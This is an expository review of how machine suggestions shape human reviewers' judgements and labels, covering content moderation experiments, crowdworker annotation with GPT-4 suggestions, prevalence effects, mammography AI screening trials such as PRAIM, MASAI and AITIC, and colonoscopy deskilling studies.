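In Google's video-review experiment, published in 2022, hints from the models of that time improved ordinary reviewers' decisions. Deodhar and colleagues had one expert and two ordinary reviewers judge each video, and treated the expert's decision as correct. The first version of the hints was a line graph of the model's scores along the video's timeline. On a sample of live traffic, it raised the precision of the ordinary reviewers' decisions by 9.8% and their sensitivity by 1.4%, compared with no hints. The second version marked suspect segments that reviewers could accept or reject, and covered 18 policies instead of 7. It raised precision by another 10.0% and sensitivity by another 5.6%. These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the underlying levels. The paper describes the experts as looking beyond the hints, so they may have seen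 them. If so, their decisions were not a fully independent check.

The effect on the number of labels was larger. With the second version, reviewers submitted 24% more labelled segments per video and took only 3% longer. The negative labels also improved. Previously, the team could only infer negatives from videos in which a reviewer had marked nothing, even though the reviewer might not have watched the whole video. Clicking "reject" recorded a judgement about a particular segment. Deodhar and colleagues call these negatives clean, which slightly overstates their quality, because reviewers could reject a segment without watching it. They suggest making reviewers watch part of each hinted segment before responding. As with any queue of flagged content, the rejections also cover only segments that the model suspected.

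Professional moderators were hard to mislead in an experiment at Snapchat. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 moderators judge posts in three formats: the post alone, the post with the rule it supposedly broke, and the post with its offending words tagged. One post in ten broke no rule, and in the two formats with explanations, another one in ten had a wrong explanation. Moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average, and tagging saved 1.34 seconds. Accuracy did not change significantly, even on posts that broke no rule or had a wrong explanation. The rule descriptions may have had little influence because few moderators read them regularly. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the descriptions only when in doubt, and another 12% ignored them. But 60% consistently used the tags, so inattention can't fully explain why accuracy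 did not change significantly.

Less experienced people did worse with faulty explanations. In *BiasX* (2023), crowdworkers judged difficult toxic posts using a model's explanations, only 60% of which were accurate. The workers were right 56.4% of the time, a drop of 7.7% from their accuracy with expert-written explanations.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much larger effect in a task that resembles moderation, checking AI-generated video ads for mistakes such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. With an AI's findings on the screen, a majority of reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two people who later reviewed the same 60 ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One person reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them.

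Some of the extra marks were probably real mistakes that people overlook on their own. Taking more time did not close the gap, as even the slower reviews without AI marked only 35% of scenes. But reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's findings about products, although only 46% of its flags were right on a separate set of scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The ads under review may have contained more defects than that set, which would justify a higher acceptance rate. Nobody had labelled those ads before the AI's findings appeared, so the researchers could not tell how much of the acceptance was misplaced trust.

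### Labels that repeat the machine's answer

The ad study shows why a platform should not test its classifier against labels from people who could see the classifier's answers as they worked. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how misleading such a test can be in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They recruited 410 crowdworkers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as distrust of vaccines, and took a majority vote of five people as the correct answer. The language model GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against the votes of people who had worked alone, but the same answers scored 0.79 against the votes of people who had seen its suggestions.

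A majority vote removes some individual mistakes but not an influence that all five voters share, and that influence may even make the vote look more reliable. All five people agreed on 38% of GPT-4's suggested tags when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% when they had not seen them. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. People working alone found 4 excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while those who saw suggestions found 19.

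The workers failed basic comprehension questions no more often with suggestions than without, so carelessness alone does not explain the effect. The effect also extends beyond crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found that expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

Reviewers can agree with a classifier more often while their labels become less accurate. Suppose a classifier answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and reviewers working alone are right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. They will agree with it in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of cases. If they see its answer and adopt it without checking in half of cases, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.74, or 87%. The classifier appears to have improved by 13 points, but the accuracy of the labels has fallen from 90% to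 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 85%.

If the classifier were right 95% of the time, the same habit would raise the share of correct labels from 90% to 92.5%. That is a good reason to show reviewers the classifier's answer when the aim is to decide current cases well. But reviewers would catch only 45% of the classifier's mistakes instead of 90%, and those mistakes are the most useful cases for training the next version.

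### Answering before the machine does

One remedy is to record the reviewer's answer before revealing the machine's. Pesapane recommends that radiologists do this and note every disagreement in writing, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar proposal. The first answer gives the operator a label that the machine did not influence, even if the reviewer later changes it.

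It is less clear that answering first improves the final decision. In one version of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess each patient before seeing the AI's prediction. They found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality.

An interface can also let the reviewer choose when to see the machine's marks. *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists had to click a button to see them, although a category for the whole examination was visible from the start. Sensitivity was 87.2% with the AI and 81.7% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, while the AUC rose by 4%. The radiologists looked longer at the tumours and covered less of the rest of the breast. The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not compare this interface with one that showed the marks immediately, so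 the delay may have made no difference.

Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output, according to the radiological society RSNA. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists probabilities, but diagnoses still got worse when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists in Yu and colleagues' analysis had seen examples of the AI's predictions during training, but large errors still misled them. Many products display a score that is not a probability. Pesapane notes that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Telling people that a suggestion comes from AI doesn't seem to help much either, since Schroeder and colleagues found that people often adopted the suggestions whether or not they were told.

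People may do better with arguments for and against several possible answers than with a single verdict from a machine. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the German law that each one broke. Some had no help, some saw one suggested law with a reason, and others saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, people who saw these arguments chose the right law more often than those who saw a single suggestion. People decided faster with a single suggestion when it was correct, but it did not improve their own explanations and sometimes made them worse. The participants played ordinary users. Moderators with a queue to clear might find several sets of arguments too slow.

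### Rare targets and rich queues

Reviewers can also change their decisions without seeing any machine output. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. One explanation is that searchers give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. Another is that they need stronger evidence before reporting a target.

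Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of low prevalence on working radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work under fictitious names. This raised the prevalence from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence was 50%, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant.

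The settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that their readings would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but it may also have made them more willing to report doubtful findings, since no healthy woman would have to come back for tests.

Filtering should push reviewers in opposite directions depending on which cases they receive. The million-post example from the previous section gives figures for moderation. For screening, suppose 0.4% of women have cancer and software flags 10% of mammograms, including those of 90% of the women with cancer.

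| | All cases | Flagged queue | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation: violating posts | 1% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Screening: mammograms with cancer | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Moderators working through the flagged queue should miss fewer violations and remove more innocent posts. In screening, the change in the flagged queue depends on how much the software filters out. Wolfe, in an editorial that Hall quotes, points out that removing half the mammograms can at most double the prevalence, from 0.4% to 0.8%. Cancer remains rare even with the heavier filtering in the table. Checking the unflagged mammograms becomes much harder, because a radiologist would read an average of 2,250 for each cancer instead of 250.

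This effect can bias audit samples. If the auditors in the million-post example missed 30% of the violations in their sample, as Wolfe's volunteers did at 1% prevalence, they would find 14 instead of 20. The platform would then estimate its sensitivity at 85% when it was 80%. False positives in the audit push the estimate the other way, but an operator can't count on the two errors cancelling out.

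An obvious countermeasure is to add artificial positives to the pile, but this can increase false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers doing a simulated screening task found more targets when the researchers inserted fake ones. In the second experiment, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and the volunteers became no better at telling targets from non-targets.

### When half the cases are cancers

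Both mechanisms appear in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), by Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it after a six-week break. The study compared these readings with the women's original screening results.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
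| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Half cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Half cancers, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to call women back. The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, and seeing its answers moved the radiologists partway back toward the original results. They dropped 168 positive readings after seeing the AI's output and added six. About two-thirds of the dropped readings were false alarms, but the rest were cancers.

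A greater readiness to say yes cannot explain the whole difference from the original screening. A standard measure of how well someone separates two groups is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Someone who only becomes readier to say yes keeps the same d′. Here it falls from about 2.4 in the original screening to 1.3 without AI, and rises to 1.8 with it. The original readers had biopsy histories and information about symptoms, which the study readers did not, and this probably accounts for part of the fall. The AI on its own scored about 2.2, so the radiologists with its answers in front of them did worse on this measure than the AI alone.

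The result also affects how to read the other experiments. Two-thirds of the cases in the British eye-tracking study were cancers, so its readers were probably in a similar frame of mind. That mix is closer to a moderator's flagged queue than to a day of breast screening. The study's figures of 71% and 39% show that missing marks can influence readers, but they do not predict how many cancers a screening programme would miss.

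The machines in these experiments also made errors far more often than a good classifier does in ordinary use. Nearly a third of the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' main set were wrong, and the software in the eye-tracking study had missed 14 of 40 cancers. When errors are rarer, each one might be more dangerous, because reviewers who rarely see the machine fail have little reason to look for failures. These experiments did not vary the machine's error rate, so they did not test this.

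Experiments lasting a few hours also cannot show whether people learn a system's weaknesses or lose their unaided skill over months. Yu and colleagues could not study learning because they had randomised the conditions. In the ad study, one reviewer working without AI marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but 12% in the last 20, while the same person's rate with AI stayed fairly steady. Observational studies of live screening, such as the German PRAIM study, can follow readers for longer, but researchers usually do not know whether every woman screened had cancer.

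Evans and colleagues propose that hospitals adopt the study's method as a routine check, slipping known cases into the ordinary workload and counting how many the radiologists catch. This would measure performance at close to normal prevalence, while the radiologists believed a real patient was waiting for the result.

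## Trials and screening records where AI decides which images people read

Studies in working screening programmes have the real patients and normal prevalence that laboratory experiments lack, but researchers don't know the true diagnosis for most of the women. The number of AI misses they can count therefore depends on how many images people still read.

### Archives that people had already read

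The safest way to test the removal of human reading is to simulate it on old mammograms. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 99,489 examinations that BreastScreen Norway, the national programme, had carried out between 2013 and 2019. Transpara scores each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Two radiologists had read every examination independently at the time. If the programme had treated scores of 1 to 5 as normal without anyone reading those examinations, the radiologists would have had 55.4% fewer to read and would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers they found at screening. Treating scores of 6 and 7 the same way would have raised the totals to 70.8% fewer examinations and 21 missed cancers.

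Those 15 are only the cancers that a radiologist noticed. The records also contain 195 interval cancers, which were found only after screening, and Transpara had given 44 of these a score of 1 to 5. Bergan and colleagues left interval cancers out of their scenarios. That is reasonable for estimating what a programme would lose by dropping the readings, since the readings had not detected these tumours either. But with interval cancers included, the AI would have cleared 59 examinations from women with cancer.

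A French simulation has the same pattern. In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first considered normal or benign, according to RT Medical. To find out how many of these second readings AI could replace, researchers applied the program MammoScreen to 55,589 mammograms from 42,419 women, as Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*. The program rated 76.6% of the mammograms as low risk. The 183 additional call-backs led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes the call-backs to the AI, but they more likely came from the second radiologists. The study's registry text on MedPath limits it to examinations that had passed a first reading, and an AI is unlikely to call back a woman it has rated low risk.

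RT Medical, a company blog that draws on a newsletter, also reports interval cancer rates of 0.47 per 1,000 in the low-risk group and 2.16 per 1,000 in the rest. The first rate implies about 20 interval cancers among the low-risk mammograms.

Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, review seven such archive studies, one of them from Córdoba in Spain. It provides the starkest contrast:

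| | Examinations rated low risk | Cancers among them that radiologists found | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, scores 1–5 | 55,150 | 15 | 44 |
| France, second readings only | about 42,600 | 1 | about 20 |
| Córdoba, scores 1–7 | about 11,400 | 0 | 13 |

The software in Córdoba had a sensitivity of 88% (100 of 113 cancers) when interval cancers were included. Its sensitivity would have been 100% if only the tumours that people had found were counted. Of the six studies in the review that measured accuracy, two counted no interval cancers.

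All three simulations suggest that the software sorts examinations well, and that radiologists would miss few of the cancers they currently find if they stopped reading the low-risk ones. But the researchers could count those cancers only because people had read every examination. Once a programme stops reading low-scoring examinations, its archive no longer records what a radiologist would have noticed in them, so nobody can use it to repeat the simulation with the next version of the software.

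In the Norwegian data, 94.8% of the cancers found at screening in Stavanger had a score of 10, compared with only 85.6% in Bergen, although both sites used the same version of Transpara. The sites used different models of X-ray machine for part of the period, which may explain the difference. If people had read only the examinations that scored 10, they would have found this difference hard to notice.

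Archives also don't establish whether women had tumours when the AI would have called them back but the radiologists cleared them. This is the selective-labels problem in the other direction. In the Danish simulation *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the AI sometimes disagreed with a radiologist about a case that no human arbitrator had considered, so the researchers had to simulate the arbitrator's decision, with the same accuracy as the original arbitrators. A screening programme has to call back the additional women the AI flags to learn whether they have tumours.

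### PRAIM: two readers and a tag

German radiologists did act on them in PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their team included staff of Vara, whose software the sites used. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to call the woman back. For each examination, a radiologist could choose between an ordinary image viewer and Vara's.

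Vara's viewer tagged examinations "normal" if the software classified them as clearly unsuspicious. Radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before opening the images, and 56.7% of all examinations received it. The viewer also had a safety net, which appeared only after the radiologist had given a reading. If the radiologist had found nothing suspicious but the software rated the examination highly suspicious, an alert marked the region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

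The safety net records the radiologist's answer before showing the software's, a remedy radiologists have proposed for automation bias. The separation is incomplete, because a radiologist who opens an examination without a "normal" tag already knows that the software has not cleared it.

The AI group consisted of 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used Vara's viewer. The safety net showed an alert for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts. Of these women, 541 were called back and 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since for more than half of the AI group only one radiologist used the viewer, and the other could have flagged the cancer without it. But 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated overall difference between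 the groups, 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Researchers will need two to three years of follow-up to learn what happened to the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected.

The "normal" tags raise the opposite concern, that a radiologist will look less carefully at an examination the software has cleared. The control group allows a rough check, because the software also scored those examinations but the ordinary viewer did not display the result:

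| Examinations the software classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Called back | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 tagged examinations to consensus, and 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. The radiologists did not send a smaller share to consensus than the control group did, as they should have if the tags had made them careless. Yet they found cancer little more than half as often. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The two groups were also not comparable to begin with.

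The reason is what Eisemann and colleagues call "reading behavior bias". Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. They did so because Vara's viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study, and because a consensus conference ran more smoothly if everybody had marked the images in the same program. Switching put more of the easy cases in the AI group and left a larger share of the cancers in the control group.

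The researchers had not foreseen this and had to reweight the data to compare women whose examinations had the same AI result and the same set of readers. Before weighting, the AI group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.0 in the other group, and 44.5 call-backs per 1,000, against 38.4. After weighting, the AI group had 17.6% more detected cancers and 2.5% fewer call-backs, though the difference in call-backs was not statistically significant. The method performed well in a simulation, and a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, showed almost none. The weighted figures are credible, but the conclusion about call-backs depends entirely on the weighting.

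The bias also matters for the supply of labels. Radiologists still read every case, but the AI's output influenced which of them read an examination with which tool, and may have influenced how long they looked. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The effect of the tag itself is unknown, because easy images take less time to read and the researchers could not time the control group.

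Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged examinations. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the call-back rate 15% lower. As with the Norwegian estimate, they could calculate this because radiologists had in fact read those examinations. The extra detections may not all benefit patients, because much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. With AI, radiologists found it in 1.4 women per 1,000, compared with 0.8 without.

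### MASAI: one reader for most women

In the Swedish trial MASAI, the software Transpara reduced the number of readings by radiologists. Under the rule in the trial's registry entry, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read each examination in the AI group that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each examination that scored 10. Every woman therefore had a human reader. The researchers expected about a tenth of examinations to score 10, so 100 examinations would need about 110 readings instead of 200. This 45% reduction is close to the 44% they later measured.

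The readers saw the scores and the software's marks on the images. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the default was to call the woman back, and radiologists were to overrule it only for obvious false alarms.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 with standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the rates at the end of the trial as 6.4 and 5.0. A higher detection rate does not show how many cancers a programme has missed, so the researchers had to wait for data on interval cancers.

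Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues give the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance that the trial would succeed if it could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The interval's upper limit is an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met that criterion. The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" in the university's headline.

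The trial did find a statistically significant difference in sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as the misses:

AI group: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Control group: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

(Gommers and colleagues, who worked from unrounded figures, report 73.8% for the control group.) The formula can make screening look better than it is. Screening with AI found an extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. On these figures, most of the extra tumours would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would presumably have appeared later, when treatment is harder, and others might never have done any harm, but the formula counts both as successes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is more encouraging, although Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons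 only descriptively.

In MASAI, about nine in ten examinations did not get a second reader's opinion, which reduced the supply of human labels. Second opinions are valuable. Bergan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one of the two readers had judged 23% of the cancers found at screening to be negative. MASAI replaced the second reader of those examinations with the software's marks, and this seems to have worked at least as well for the women in the trial. But when a sole reader has seen a low score and judges the mammogram normal, that judgment is weak evidence that the score was right.

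### AITIC: no reader for most women

The AITIC trial tested the most drastic arrangement. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues at the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes it in detail. Between March 2022 and January 2024, the researchers put the examinations of 31,301 women through two processes. In the standard process, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the AI process, the Transpara software classed examinations it scored from 1 to 7 as normal with no human involvement, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

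| | Standard process | AI process |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that no radiologist read | 0 | 19,917 |
| Radiologists' readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Women called back | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The number of readings fell by 63.6%, which is near the upper end for designs of this type. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that such designs removed between 20% and 70% of examinations. But the 63.6% reduction is for the AI process alone. The registry text in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)* specifies "double reading of all cases with and without Transpara software", so no woman in the trial depended on the software alone. Together, the two processes took about 85,000 readings, more than the hospital would have needed without the trial.

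The AI process passed its test on cancer detection but failed the one on call-backs, because the call-back rate rose by 14.8% in relative terms and the researchers had set a limit of 5%. Allegretto mistakenly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that call-backs met the criterion. About 220 more women had to return for tests, and 30 more cancers were found. That is roughly the usual yield, since about 13% of the women called back in both processes had cancer.

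Standard double reading found 24 cancers that the AI process missed, and the AI process found 54 that double reading missed. Of the 24 cancers that the AI process missed, 11 were in examinations that the software had closed without a radiologist reading them. The other 13, more than half, must have been in examinations that radiologists had read with AI support.

Results differed between ordinary mammography and tomosynthesis, in which the machine takes X-rays from several angles and assembles them into slices. With mammography, the AI process found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and raised the call-back rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, neither the detection rate nor the call-back rate changed much, and the number of readings by radiologists fell by 65.5%, compared with 62.1% for mammography.

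Although the totals for tomosynthesis were stable, nine of the 11 cancers in unread examinations were in tomosynthesis. That is about one per 1,000 unread examinations, compared with about one per 5,400 in mammography. The software may be worse at reading tomosynthesis than mammography, or radiologists may be better at it, because the slices reveal tumours that a flat image hides. If radiologists are better at it, those in the standard process would have exposed more of the software's errors in tomosynthesis, while some of its errors in mammography would have gone unnoticed.

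An earlier study from the same hospital suggests that comparison readers who cannot see the AI's answer are important for finding cancers in the examinations it rates as lowest risk. In the year before AITIC began, radiologists in Córdoba read all examinations with the software's findings on the screen. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) reports that only one of the 108 cancers found was among the 7,917 examinations in the software's lowest risk category. In AITIC, where the standard readers worked without AI, 11 cancers were found among 19,917 such examinations, more than four times the rate.

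The numbers are small, so chance could explain the difference. But it goes in the same direction as in PRAIM, where radiologists who could see the "normal" tag also found fewer cancers in the mammograms that carried it. If readers defer to a low score, they will find fewer of the software's errors, and the software will look safer than it is. The 2023 study could not have detected such errors any other way, because it counted every woman the radiologists did not call back as free of cancer.

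AITIC cannot compare the two processes on interval cancers, which are those that appear between screening rounds. When the standard readers found one of the 11 tumours that the software had cleared, the woman had treatment before it could become an interval cancer. A tumour that both processes missed counts against both equally. MASAI could make the comparison because each woman went through only one process, but for the same reason it could not show what a second radiologist would have seen in a particular examination.

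In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for substitutes for human reading, namely automated checks of image quality and "continuous postmarket surveillance of AI performance", before a programme leaves a large share of its examinations unread by people.

The time saved may also be smaller than a cut of two-thirds suggests. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian analysis from January 2026, points out that reading a screening examination takes only 30 to 60 seconds and is one of many tasks at a breast centre. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would therefore have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload.

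### What can replace the missing readings

When no person reads an examination, the screening programme loses a human label but can still get an outcome label. If the software missed a tumour and a doctor later diagnoses it, a cancer registry records the diagnosis. The programme can then match that record to the woman's last mammogram and look up the software's score.

Screening programmes relied on such records before AI, because human readers also miss many cancers. In Germany, double reading detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

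A screening programme may replace an AI model before it learns how many cancers the model missed, because outcome labels arrive more slowly than software updates. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times.

Outcome labels are also scarce. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and has 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the rate in MASAI's control group. It should expect 88 interval cancers a year, but chance alone will vary the count from about 70 to 106. If a faulty update raised the true rate by 20%, the expected count would be 106, so after waiting two years the programme would have only about an even chance of seeing a count outside that range.

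Auditing a sample would be faster but laborious. In the Norwegian data, about one in 3,700 examinations with scores of 1 to 5 contained a cancer that radiologists could find. A sample would need about 37,000 examinations to include ten such cancers, and auditors would take 300 to 600 hours to read them at the usual speed. In the moderation example, 10,000 labels were enough to find 20 missed violations. Auditors would also miss some of the ten cancers because of the prevalence effect.

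Researchers can catch slow-growing tumours by following women for longer. For a Dutch simulation that cancer.fr summarises, the Netherlands Cancer Registry supplied four years of outcomes on 42,236 mammograms. But longer follow-up makes the labels even older. Many of these tumours are found at the next screening round, so their labels depend on how well the mammograms in that round are read.

This could become a problem for training. The developers of the models in PRAIM took their labels from radiologists' reports, marks that radiologists had drawn on more than 200,000 images, and biopsies. They used later screening rounds to confirm that examinations labelled normal were normal. That check is sound as long as people read the later examination. If the same software clears a woman in both rounds and nobody reads her images, images of a slow-growing tumour that the software doesn't recognise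 would enter the training data as confirmed normals.

There seems to be no published report of a screening programme retraining its AI on examinations done after the AI was introduced. Eisemann and colleagues state that none of the three model updates during PRAIM used data from the study. Breast screening records therefore offer no evidence yet on whether retraining on data that a model has shaped does the damage seen in simulations.

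## Lost skill and drifting accuracy observed in clinics

Screening trials compare radiologists who have AI with radiologists who don't, but they do not test whether months of work with AI change how well a radiologist reads images without it. Any such change would affect the supply of labels, because the accuracy of an audit sample depends on the unaided judgement of the people who label it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. The software draws a box on the live video around anything that resembles a polyp. It does not select which patients the doctor examines, so this evidence concerns skill and not the effects of filtered queues.

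### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. A processor automatically switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

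The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In a trial that started after AI arrived, only the last two rows would have been compared, and AI would have appeared to raise detection by 2.9 points. Yet doctors using AI did no better than they had without it before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials of colonoscopy AI may come from weakened control groups. This could also happen in a mammography trial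 if the same radiologists read for both groups.

A detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors. Roughly,

detection rate = share of patients with an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one.

If 40% of the patients had an adenoma before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 71% of those patients. The later rate of 22.4% could mean that 40% of patients still had an adenoma and doctors found adenomas in only 56% of them, or that doctors were still finding them in 71% but only 31.5% of the new patients had one. The records can't distinguish between these explanations because pathologists examine only what doctors remove, so a missed adenoma gets no label.

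### What else changed that winter

The study did not randomise patients between the two periods, and the patients did change. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma after AI arrived were 0.70 times the earlier odds, and adjusting for age and sex only changed this to 0.69.

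Differences in why patients were examined are harder to account for. The researchers did not know the reason for 37% of the patients, and their adjustment separated only patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, from everyone else. Polyp detection can vary considerably with the reason for examination. In the first two phases of a later Norwegian trial, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those with symptoms (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

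Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies also rose, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list. The doctors' total workload may therefore have grown much less than the colonoscopy count. But patients from a waiting list may differ from those who came before, and the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

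The fall was also uneven. The detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 male doctors, a change that could be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, 26 of them patients of the five women. Rates also fell most at centres where they had started high, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

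Two other figures make a general loss of skill look slightly less likely. Doctors who overlook more adenomas should also find fewer per patient among patients in whom they find any, but the average was 1.91 before and 1.92 after. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change either. Both comparisons have wide margins of error, so they are only weak evidence.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail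 to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

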